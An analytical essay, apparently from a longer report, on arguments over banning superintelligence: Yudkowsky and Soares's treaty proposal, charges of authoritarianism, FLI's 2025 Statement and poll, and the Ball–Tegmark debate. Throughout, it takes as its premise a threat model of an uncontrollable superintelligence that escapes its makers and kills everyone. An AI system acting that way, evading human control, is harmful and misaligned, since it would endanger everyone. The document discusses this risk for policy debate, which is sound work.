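Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of Collier's essay that his case doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability. The book supports him with an image of AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, except the top one, which explodes and kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung is the top. A slow climb would not help if no one could recognise the last safe rung. Collier answers that gradual progress does let people learn where the danger is, and she doesn't think the book refutes this. How much coercion anyone should accept depends a good deal on which of them is right about the warning signs, and neither can settle that with evidence from current systems.

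In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a New Statesman review, Watkins (2025) writes mostly about Yudkowsky and his admirers, and treats Yudkowsky's fear of AI as a fear of death. His only remark on enforcement is that the book contains no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres "this time". Yudkowsky had never proposed nuclear strikes, and the book still includes conventional ones.

### How the authors defend the use of state power

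On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have banned chemical weapons. They say that restricting one research programme matters a lot to the AI industry but is "a drop in the bucket" for governments. They also say that the bar for state intervention should not be low, and that superintelligence meets any reasonable bar.

They also say that a ban need not be particularly invasive if it comes soon, while leading AI systems still need so much hardware that inspectors can find it. They suggest that if chips and algorithms keep improving, a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years. A mild ban would then no longer be possible, and a government that accepted their argument in 2025 but did nothing until 2035 would have to choose between inspecting laptops and giving up.

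MIRI's researchers were less dismissive of the charge a few months later, conceding in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that their proposal creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk".

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky also says what kind of authority each kind of danger justifies. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, he would by default leave the decision to them and the company. If it can hurt bystanders, as cigarette smoke can, cities or countries should try different laws, and people can choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for international negotiation and treaties. Of the dangers he mentions, he puts only superintelligence in the last group.

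A person can hold this principle and still oppose most of what governments do, which answers some of the libertarian worry. But the principle does not specify who decides whether a product belongs in the last group. Governments could make a similar claim about research on dangerous viruses, or about coal. With AI, the decision would depend on forecasts that experts dispute.

Yudkowsky says the predictable, avoidable force he defends is how an "ideal state" works, and that not all actual countries are like that. He also grants that predictable laws can be terribly unjust, such as one that makes a peasant hand over two thirds of the harvest. These concessions matter for a worldwide treaty because some of the governments enforcing it at home would fall short of that ideal.

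Chilson had also warned that the book's rhetoric risks inviting terrorism, and noted that the authors give the subject only a two-sentence footnote. Yudkowsky answers at much greater length in his essay. He says that unlawful violence could not stop AI. If somebody drove one company out of business, its rivals would buy the chips and its researchers would move to other firms. Stopping 5 percent of the research, he says, would only delay the end slightly.

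Yudkowsky makes a good argument against attacking AI companies, and it applies equally to weak laws. He writes that the force that could prevent extinction would have to be "everywhere and reliable". A ban with gaps would fail for the same reason a lone attacker would. So the more convincingly he argues against individual violence, the more he commits himself to the worldwide enforcement that worries Chilson.

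### The complaint that a treaty is too weak

A LessWrong reviewer with a background in social science and national security found the plan far too mild. The review, *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, compares it to warning that drug cartels are about to fight a war in your street and then asking the homeowners' association for a stern resolution. The authors' hopes remind the reviewer of the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the 1920s treaty that banned war.

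The reviewer is also surprised that the authors compare AI to nuclear weapons so often but never mention the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to destroy its own bombs once that control was in place. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The reviewer says governments were much more favourable to such a plan in 1946 than they are now to one for AI.

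When a commenter asked for an alternative that would work, someone who appears to be the reviewer replied that there isn't one, then described measures that would at least match the danger. Governments could create a world government and have it ban AI. Or they could force everyone who knows how to build AI into a kind of monastery without technology, and hunt down those who refused with ten times the ferocity of the campaign against al-Qaeda. If this meant risking a nuclear war with China, they would have to accept that. The writer doubted that either plan would succeed and called a world government nearly impossible. They suggested that it might be better to try to make AI unprofitable, because somebody will build it as long as it is profitable.

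These are the reviewer's estimate of what the authors' beliefs imply, not recommendations, and they describe the kind of regime that the book's critics fear. Chilson's complaint and this one can both be true, because a ban could be harsh enough to damage free societies and still let one secret project through, as Max More predicted of Bill Joy's proposal in 2000.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website. They say critics who expect cheating imagine leaders who see a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, rather than leaders who know the project is suicide. They note that North Korea defied the world to get nuclear weapons but has not used them. If one government still failed to understand the danger, they argue, a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia could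 make defiance too dangerous to try.

Commenters on the LessWrong review made similar points. One thought an agreement among a few powers to destroy data centres they could not monitor would take far less effort than a world government. The commenter also noted that a nuclear war, unlike most wars, would kill the leaders who started it, but thought the failure of the Baruch Plan meant humanity would probably fail with AI too.

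So the authors can avoid a world government if most powerful leaders come to share their beliefs. But a treaty among half-convinced governments would probably have more cheating, and these governments would have to use surveillance and threats instead of relying on fear of superintelligence, as the authors want.

### MacAskill's worry about half-convinced governments

The philosopher Will MacAskill fears that people partly persuaded by the book's alarm will make bad trade-offs, such as centralising AI development so much that a takeover by a few humans becomes more likely. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10 percent and wants governments to be able to monitor computing power and slow AI down. He also lists coups and concentrated power among the dangers that could ruin humanity's future.

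The book does not propose this. On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that their treaties would also stop governments from building superintelligence. But a government could accept their warning without accepting the treaties. A president who thought superintelligence extremely dangerous and did not trust China to stop might close the private laboratories and put their best researchers in one secret state project. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect such a project to kill everyone as surely as a private one, but they could not prevent others from using their book to justify it.

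Their own plan has a related problem when the ban ends. They say that nobody should build superintelligence "at least in anything like today's world", so somebody would eventually have to decide that the world had changed enough. By then the largest collections of AI chips would be in a limited number of supervised data centres, and whoever controlled those sites would have an enormous advantage in the race that followed.

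### What arms control shows

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and the record supports them on this narrow point. Norway and Iran both belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Norway has remained free, and nobody blames the treaty for Iran's government. International inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants, and most citizens never meet them. Governments can back a treaty with sanctions and threats without becoming authoritarian at home.

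Arms control does reach ordinary people, however, through the laws each country passes to carry out a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make the banned activities crimes. Federal prosecutors used the American law to charge Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had an affair with her husband. Bond was sentenced to six years, but in 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it did not think Congress had meant the law to cover such a local crime. Some other members of the convention have no court that would overrule prosecutors in this way. A treaty's effect on people at home seems to depend mostly on the courts and elections they already have.

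Secrecy about nuclear weapons did more harm to individuals. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, after a hearing that examined his left-wing associations and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The government was protecting its own weapons programme, not enforcing a treaty. But the case is still a fair warning about the draft treaty's plan to monitor people with dangerous knowledge, because it happened in a democracy with working courts.

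The authors' example of force abroad is the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which they cite as a precedent for such a "treaty and enforcement regime". The strike shows that a country can bomb another's facilities without becoming a dictatorship, but it is a poor example of treaty enforcement. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no clause allowing members to attack one another, and the Security Council had not authorised the strike. Iran responded by suspending its cooperation with the inspectors.

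The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a worse precedent, and one the authors would not want. The American and British governments said that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Inspectors had found no stockpiles, but the invasion went ahead and overthrew the government. The invading armies found no stockpiles either. An AI ban would rely partly on the same sort of evidence, and a small secret data centre would be much harder to confirm than a missile.

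However, governments often leave strong powers unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections, but no member has ever requested one. Yudkowsky and Soares could take this as a sign that an agency with alarming powers may use them cautiously, though anyone who thinks a treaty is too weak could conclude that inspections would not happen.

MIRI's Aaron Scher qualified these comparisons in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, saying that governments had done similar things before "to some extent" but warning his audience not to conclude that the proposal was normal. He described the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a deal in which most countries give up nuclear weapons and may use nuclear power in return. The deal works partly because inspectors can tell the two apart, since power stations usually need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent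 and weapons need about 90 percent.

A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still have all the nuclear electricity it wanted, but a country that joined an AI ban would also have to give up many of AI's future benefits. The same training that makes a model better at medicine or programming might also make it more dangerous, and the book proposes setting the limit well below a fatal level that nobody can yet identify. Chilson is right on this point about AI being a general-purpose technology.

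The chemical treaty handles this problem by allowing companies to make many toxic substances for industry or medicine, in amounts that fit those uses. A superintelligence ban could not make exceptions based on purpose if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter what its makers intended. Inspectors would have to stop well-meaning researchers as firmly as malicious ones, so the law would restrict many more honest people than a ban on nerve gas does.

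Arms control has also survived failures. Syria used sarin after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared its stockpile destroyed. Other governments responded with sanctions and some air strikes, but were largely resigned to the violations. Governments that believed a single failure of an AI ban would be fatal would have reason to inspect more people, strike on weaker evidence, and tolerate less obstruction from courts than they have when controlling uranium or nerve gas.

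## The October 2025 Statement and the objection that a ban needs a global authority

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could criticise a plan that included chip limits and airstrikes. The Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI released on 22 October 2025, gave critics much less detail to criticise. Its signatories call only for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

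In the preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the organisers acknowledge that AI tools may bring great benefits, then list the worries that the race to superintelligence has raised, including economic obsolescence, "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", risks to national security, and human extinction. Their critics see loss of liberty as a danger of the ban itself.

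The signatories do not say who would enforce the ban or who would judge whether scientists agree, and they do not mention a treaty, an agency, a penalty or a limit on computing power. Nolan's (2025) Fortune report from the morning of the release, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, presented the Statement as an appeal to the AI laboratories to stop. But a company can't prohibit its rivals from doing anything. Only governments can, and the main objection to the Statement starts from that fact.

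### Who signed it

FLI found signatories who agree on little else. Its launch announcement, now on its website as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who founded modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the field's standard textbook. The signatories from American politics included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Others included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

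Nate Soares, co-author of the book, signed too. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Soares would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

The number of signatures on the Statement rose quickly and then almost stopped. FLI reported more than 15,000 on the evening of the release, and Mowshowitz counted 32,214 a few days later. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number above 50,000, and around the end of October FLI's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gave it as almost 65,000. By July 2026 it was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Statement had gained fewer than 7,000 names in the roughly eight months since the end of October.

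### What the poll asked

FLI released a national poll with the Statement. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, by text message and through an online panel. Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI", reproduced in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The description defined these as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence. Respondents also read that many researchers thought such systems might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

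The pollsters then asked how superhuman AI should be developed, and offered answers ranging from never to "as quickly as possible". Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent opposed development until someone proves it safe and controllable, or opposed it altogether, and 5 percent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

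Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64 percent into 30 percent who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and 34 percent who would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only the second group's view resembles the Statement's position, since the first group wants a permanent ban. The article's publisher discloses that it receives money from FLI.

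The 5 percent are the respondents who chose "as quickly as possible". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, turned that figure into the claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which is defensible if a race means maximum speed. But Bryson Gillette counted 16 percent as "bought in" to superhuman AI, which included people who would let companies develop it through normal business processes. Another 16 percent were ambiguous. A majority of 64 to 16 is still very large, so Tegmark did not need the stronger claim.

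None of the published results cover the burdens of enforcement, such as inspections, chip registers or sanctions. The pollsters did ask who should decide whether and how to develop such AI. The most popular answer was international scientific organisations, just ahead of national regulators, and AI companies came fourth. 65 percent thought that the "concentration of power in whoever creates technology" was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Many Americans apparently would trust an international body to make the decision but fear what any single owner of the technology might do with it.

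### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball replied to the Statement on X on 22 October. He had recently left the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was a senior policy adviser and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and had joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He later became OpenAI's head of strategic futures, a post he held by September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

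He called the Statement counterproductive and silly. People find it pleasant to sign, he argued, only because it leaves out the policy, and any real version of that policy "would not feel nice to sign". Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes the central passages of the post. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can show that a superintelligence is safe without building it, or at least large parts of it.
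2. While the prohibition lasts, only a group with official permission may do that building. Governments would have to create a "sanctioned venue and institution" for it.
3. The prohibition has to cover the whole world, because otherwise somebody will build a superintelligence as soon as it becomes technically possible.
4. So the sanctioned institution would be a global one, run by a consortium of governments, and it would have a monopoly on the technology.

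Ball pointed out that governments already have "militaries, police, and a monopoly on legitimate violence", and concluded that this "sounds to me like the worst possible way to build superintelligence". He agreed that the current race between a few private laboratories is not ideal, but thought a government monopoly could be more dangerous.

Ball's objection does not depend on AI staying weak. In a recorded debate with Tegmark later in 2025, he guessed that by about 2030 there would be a system that had largely solved mathematics and was better than he was at programming and legal reasoning, but he did not think it would endanger everyone. He also put the last step of his argument more cautiously there, saying that a ban would leave "a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind" (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*).

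Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's argument and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. His support mattered because the United States would have to lead any worldwide prohibition, and the administration he worked for was hostile to the idea. Michael Kratsios, who ran the office where Ball had worked, had recently dismissed the existential risk from AI, and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

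Mowshowitz noticed a tension in Krishnan's position, because Krishnan had also said he did not expect AGI any time soon, let alone superintelligence. If Krishnan was right, a ban on superintelligence would stop nobody for years, so it would hardly be a ban on AI.

### Whether the monopoly follows

Ball's argument is a version of the authoritarianism charge that focuses on concentrated control. It is better than most versions because he tries to show that a ban would lead to a world government even if its supporters do not want one, instead of assuming that they do.

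The claim that researchers must build superintelligence to learn how to make it safe is more plausible in the weaker form he used in the debate, where he said they would have to build "at least big parts of it" and test them in a constrained setting. But this weaker claim makes a monopoly less likely. If tests on parts, or on less capable systems, can establish safety, many laboratories can run them, and a prohibition on superintelligence itself need not stop them. A central project would be necessary only if safety could be established solely by testing a real superintelligence.

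In that case, the Statement's wording raises a different problem for Ball. Scientists must agree that the development "will be done" safely, so their consensus has to come first. A sanctioned institution that built a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe would break the prohibition, which makes no exception for official projects. The signatories also want the ban to stay at least until both conditions are met, but they do not ask anyone to make sure that they are. So if Ball is right that nobody can show safety in advance, the ban would never end under the Statement's terms.

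Ball could fairly answer that governments would not behave this way. A permanent ban would deny everyone the cures and wealth that superintelligence might bring, so pressure to find a way out would grow. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty supports him, because its agency would both police the moratorium and research powerful AI, much as he predicted.

The agency in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would have a lot of power and could abuse it, but it would not have the monopoly that Ball describes, because the treaty would not let anyone build a superintelligence.

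Permission can also go to more than one group. The US Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines companies may test on people and sell, but it does not run a state drug company, and rival firms regularly apply to it. Ball can reasonably reply that if one escaped superintelligence could kill everyone, governments would want very few places working on it, perhaps only one. His prediction is therefore more plausible to people who think the technology is more dangerous.

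A ban can also apply across borders without a global body to run it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They set up no inspectorate, and each government monitored the others with its own instruments. The three kept to the treaty well, but France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. Yudkowsky and Soares could not accept exceptions like these for superintelligence.

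The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The two treaties suggest that governments can do without a central authority when a breach is easy to see from outside. Atmospheric explosions and the largest data centres are easy to see, but small clusters of chips, like germ laboratories, are harder to detect.

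Ball identifies a real risk in bans that governments plan to end by doing the forbidden research themselves, but he does not show that every ban must work this way. Paul Roetzer, who founded the Marketing AI Institute and discussed Ball's post on his podcast, thinks AI needs regulation but doubts that the superpowers can currently negotiate it. If they can't, there will be no global ban, and so no global monopoly resulting from it.

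### The replies that month

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, defended signing a statement of an aim before anyone has a plan. As Mowshowitz summarises him, a vague statement shows people that many others care about the same thing, and they can work out the details afterwards. That answers the complaint that the Statement was silly because it lacked a policy, since few movements have begun with a finished bill.

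In Alexander's order of events, agreement on the aim may hide disagreement about the means. Bannon is a nationalist who has spent years attacking international institutions, and Rice was the American ambassador to one of them, the United Nations. They could both sign a sentence against superintelligence, but it is hard to imagine them both supporting an inspectorate that could enter American data centres if other countries voted for it. FLI's coalition is impressive partly because nobody has asked its members to agree on how to enforce a ban.

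Alexander also disputed Ball's picture of how a ban would work, and asked why even that version would be worse than doing nothing. Ball had compared a government monopoly with an imperfect private race, so the answer depends on how badly he thinks the race might end. Suppose the race carries a 5 percent chance of extinction, and a government project carries a 3 percent chance of extinction plus a 10 percent chance of lasting tyranny. Someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad as extinction would score the project at

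3 + (0.5 × 10) = 8,

which is worse than the race at 5. But if the race had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the same person would choose the project easily. The numbers are invented, but they show why Ball and the signatories could agree about the dangers of government power and still reach opposite conclusions about the Statement. They also show that Alexander's question does not settle the matter in his favour. Ball, who expects very capable systems without catastrophe, can consistently answer that the project is worse.

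Mowshowitz thought Ball and Krishnan had set up a false choice between building superintelligence as soon as possible and creating a global organisation "with essentially unchecked power". He complained that nobody could look for a third option while critics treated every objection to the race as support for such an organisation. In reply to Ball's jibe, he said that a policy of building a superintelligence shortly after it becomes possible would not feel nice to sign either.

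Mowshowitz has a point about the burden of proof. By his account, Ball and Krishnan offered no third option. But he did not say what one would be either, and a critic may fairly ask him to.

His claim that "any reasonable implementation" would not pause or substantially affect AI development for the next few years was weaker. It relied on the view of the Statement's loudest opponents that superintelligence is not close. However, the draft treaty that Soares helped write would have outlawed training runs smaller than ones companies had already completed, and he would presumably call it reasonable.

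A commenter whom Mowshowitz names only as Simeon argued that a ban does not require central power, because countries ban technologies they consider unsafe all the time without centralising power. He also said that Ball's imagined institution was far from the "centralization-safety Pareto frontier", meaning that governments could get the same safety with much less centralisation, or more safety with the same amount.

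Human cloning supports Simeon's argument. Dozens of countries forbid it in their own criminal law, no international inspectorate enforces the rule, and nobody is known to have produced a cloned person. The editing of human embryos supports it less well. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The law worked as it usually does, by punishing someone after the event. Ordinary law might be enough for superintelligence if the first violation were survivable, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would be, so Simeon's reply works best for people who fear superintelligence less than they do.

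Simeon added that people can prove a system safe before they build it. Mowshowitz, who was on Simeon's side, doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thought the realistic goal was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most technologies. He thereby conceded part of Ball's starting point. His goal also makes the Statement's condition easier to meet, since scientists often reach consensus without proof.

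Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour. He said people were right to demand an end to the practice before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". British history supports this. The Factory Act of 1833 kept children under nine out of most textile mills, a definition of childhood that few people would accept now, and later laws raised the age.

Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are much easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence. Mowshowitz was not sure the difference mattered, because the principle was the same. It does matter to the authoritarianism charge. Britain could protect children in Manchester whatever happened in factories abroad, and Parliament could take its time correcting its first definition. A country that bans superintelligence on its own gets no protection from one built elsewhere, so it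 has a reason to press its rule on others. Tegmark's comparison shows that people may demand a ban before they can define what it covers, but it is little help in judging how much force the ban would need.

### What Ball would have accepted

Ball granted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery "makes sense, I suppose". He said he would have remained silent if the signatories had simply written "we shouldn't do this ever". He worried about the promise to lift the ban once somebody showed that superintelligence was safe, because he did not understand how existing research could continue under such a rule.

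Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, was surprised. He imagined the organisers had included the conditions as a "conciliatory/compromise/nuance clause" to make the text more appealing to people like Ball, and he guessed they were wrong. Mowshowitz agreed that most readers would see the conditions as a concession. He also suspected Ball was mistaken about himself and would have objected to a permanent ban on other grounds.

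Taken at face value, the concession means Ball objected to the project that would be set up to end the ban, rather than to the ban itself. A permanent ban would need at least as much enforcement as a temporary one, because governments would still have to find secret projects, monitor chips and deal with countries that refused to join. If Ball could have let a permanent ban pass without comment, then coercion of states and surveillance of people did not drive his objection.

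On a less generous reading, Ball may have been willing to ignore "We shouldn't do this ever" because it sounds like a moral declaration that nobody would try to turn into law. The Statement's conditions made it look like a policy, so he analysed it as one. His worry about existing research fits this reading, because separating forbidden work from permitted work would be no easier under a permanent ban.

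The signatories disagree about whether the prohibition should ever be lifted. Russell said in the launch announcement that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and would simply require adequate safety measures. On his reading, superintelligence would face something like the rules for aircraft and medicines. That is far from a world monopoly, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". Bengio spoke of how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of such machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far". If FLI had satisfied Ball by removing the conditions for lifting the prohibition, Moore and Fry could have signed just as readily, but Russell and Bengio probably could not have.

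The conditions also serve liberty in a way a permanent ban would not, because they require public support before the ban ends. Ordinary people would have a say in a major decision that a few companies now make. But both conditions have to hold, so the ban would stay in place if most people wanted superintelligence and scientists were still divided. A parliament that passed the ban could still repeal it without meeting the conditions, though a treaty would be harder to undo.

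The signatories also don't specify which public has to agree. FLI polled only Americans, and if "buy-in" means roughly what Bryson Gillette meant by "bought in", buy-in was 16 percent. A worldwide prohibition would presumably need support in many countries, including some where pollsters can't safely ask about it.

One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, "from fire to the printing press", had ever met the two conditions for lifting the ban. The reader thought they were an excuse to suppress publicly visible AI more or less indefinitely, until a secret military project or a Chinese one made it obvious that the ban had failed. Most past technologies could not plausibly have killed everyone, so it is reasonable to ask more of superintelligence. But the reader is probably right that the conditions would be very hard to meet, and a ban that lasts longer than people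 will tolerate is the kind most likely to end in a secret state programme.

### Dictatorships and monopolies

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that a Western retreat would hand Beijing a monopoly, that North Korea or Iran might pursue the technology in secret, and that criminals and terrorists might develop black-market versions from leaked code or in underground laboratories. It says the Statement would stifle open research in democratic countries and so empower "the very actors it fears most".

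This is almost the reverse of Ball's complaint. Ball worries that a worldwide ban would create too strong an authority, while the Mindplex critic worries that a ban would bind only law-abiding countries. The objections apply to different bans, but an opponent can combine them by arguing that a partial ban would let dictators get superintelligence first, and that a complete one would require somebody with enough power to make dictators obey.

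Supporters of a ban have to reject one half of that dilemma. The statement does not limit the ban to the West or exempt China. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed it, argued that neither side "wins" by building something much smarter than itself that it demonstrably can't control. He thought the US and Chinese governments could recognise this, and pointed out that Xi Jinping had personally asked Joe Biden for an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

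Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set an encouraging but small precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up nothing, since neither wanted to delegate that decision, and the agreement included no means of verification. A ban on superintelligence would ask both countries to give up something that many of their officials want. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the October statement, which shows that the worry exists in China too, though he does not speak for the Chinese government.

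The argument about dictators also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence will be able to use it. If Harris is right about control, a Chinese superintelligence would be as much a disaster for China as for anyone else, and China would not gain a monopoly. The Mindplex critic's scenario is frightening only if people can control such systems, and in that case the same question arises about American companies and the American government.

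One person signed the Statement largely for this reason. In his forum post *The perpetual technological cage*, he argues that all of humanity would share the risks of superintelligence while the United States, China or both would take most of the benefits. He expects the first countries to have it would stop others from developing it, "with force if necessary". He compares them to the first nuclear powers, which used non-proliferation treaties to keep others out, and notes that Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons in exchange for assurances. He thinks a monopoly on superintelligence would be worse because it would limit "the means of invention itself", perhaps for ever.

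When a commenter asked why he assumed a superintelligence would obey anyone, he answered that uncontrolled failure was the primary risk. He was describing a second danger, which would remain even if the laboratories learned to control their systems.

The signatory's fear is very close to Ball's. Both expect a few governments to hold the most powerful technology ever made and to use force to keep others from having it. Ball thinks a ban would cause this, while the signatory thinks the race will. The signatory also says he might accept some risk in building superintelligence if it benefited all humanity, and he wants a global consensus and major international reform first. Ball would see those conditions as requiring the global institution he warned about.

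Part of their disagreement may come from how much say they expect to have over superintelligence. Ball compares a global body with competition among companies that are mostly American and answer to American law. People in most other countries have no vote over those companies or the government that regulates them. A global body on which their own governments had seats might spread control over superintelligence more widely than competition would, provided the largest powers did not run it.

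## Late 2025: Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debate the ban

In October 2025 Dean Ball argued that a prohibition on superintelligence would give some group of governments a monopoly on it. A month later Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied at length and defended a milder policy than the one Ball had attacked.

Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, released their debate on 21 November. It lasts an hour and 51 minutes, and the motion was the prohibition the Statement calls for. Shapira makes the show to warn people about extinction from AI, but he mostly let his guests question each other. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has the fuller transcript. Nathan Labenz, who introduces it, had signed the Statement but thought Ball made strong points about the difficulty of turning it into law.

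### Product law in place of a ban

Tegmark opened by asking what rejecting the Statement would mean. He said companies could then build superintelligence even if nobody wanted it or agreed that it was controllable, and that the United States had more rules for sandwiches than for superintelligence.

Ball answered that a ban would need a statute defining what it forbids. He expected a highly capable system by about 2030, which he called GPT-7 for the sake of argument, and he did not think it would be inherently dangerous. Many definitions of superintelligence would cover it, he said, so legislators trying to ban dangerous systems would probably ban this one too.

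Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. A company would have to show independent experts with no financial stake that its powerful system would not cause certain harms, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. The experts would weigh the remaining harms against the benefits. If the company failed to convince them, it could try again later.

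Regulators would sort systems into classes by the harm they could plausibly do. A translation program would face almost no requirements, because its mistakes would mostly embarrass people, while a system that designed DNA would face many more. Tegmark thought nobody could yet make the case for a superintelligence, so the race to build one would slow, perhaps for 20 years, while work on medical tools and self-driving cars went ahead. He also expected companies to compete to meet the standards, as drug companies do. He guessed that the leading AI companies spend about 1 percent of their budgets on safety.

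This would still stop superintelligence for now, but by putting the burden of proof on the company. Ball's October argument about a monopoly does not apply to it, because the regulator would not build anything.

Tegmark's main comparison was with medicines. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. He said a rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would have been a foolish response, since the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead make companies run trials and measure all the side effects. The comparison is reasonable, but he got the history wrong. He said the drug left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs. The worldwide total was probably somewhat above 10,000, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the drug, because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. The few American cases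 came mostly from samples that the manufacturer had given to doctors. The correct history supports Tegmark's argument better than his version does, because an official with the power to withhold permission prevented a disaster that nobody yet understood.

Tegmark also said that a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a nuclear reactor, and can then choose any design it likes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set that figure as a policy goal, and Congress did not put it in a statute. This slightly supports Ball, who had replied that informal guidance pushes companies towards particular designs. A bigger problem for Tegmark's comparison is that engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown because they know how pumps and valves fail, but they have no such knowledge about a machine more capable than its testers. Tegmark would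 withhold permission for that reason, whereas Ball doubts that anyone could write a meaningful test.

The third comparison was with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. Virologists need special laboratories and prior approval for some of this work, but AI companies need no approval to try to build systems that improve themselves. Tegmark argued that lawsuits are no remedy for a pandemic, because no researcher could pay the damages. Ball agreed, saying that if someone used an AI model to start a pandemic that cost $100 trillion, the courts could bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most victims without compensation.

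These comparisons differ on when permission is required. Drug companies need approval before they sell a drug, reactor companies before construction, and some virologists before an experiment. Tegmark mostly described his AI rule as a condition for launching a product. But the Statement is about development, and a superintelligence that nobody could control might do its damage inside the laboratory. A rule that applied only at launch would be mild and could come too late. If it applied before training, officials would have to know who was training what, and would soon want something like the chip registers and inspections in the draft treaty. Tegmark said that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence before people can control it, but he did not explain how officials would find out that somebody was trying.

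### Why Tegmark kept the Statement vague

Many people had asked Tegmark why the Statement was not concrete enough to become law. He said he had kept it vague on purpose, and adapted his child-labour argument to child pornography. Broad agreement on a ban came first, he argued, and it created the political will for experts to work out the definitions. He hoped the Statement would create the same political will, and that policymakers like Ball would write the law.

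American legal history supports Tegmark here. Congress's 1977 law against child pornography protected children under 16, and a 1984 law raised the age to 18. But few people feared the details of that ban, whereas Ball objects to the enforcement of a superintelligence ban, which Tegmark wanted to leave until later. Ball said he would have reacted less strongly to a call to investigate the danger, or to work out what guarantees laboratories should be able to give about their models.

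### Ball's case against an approval agency

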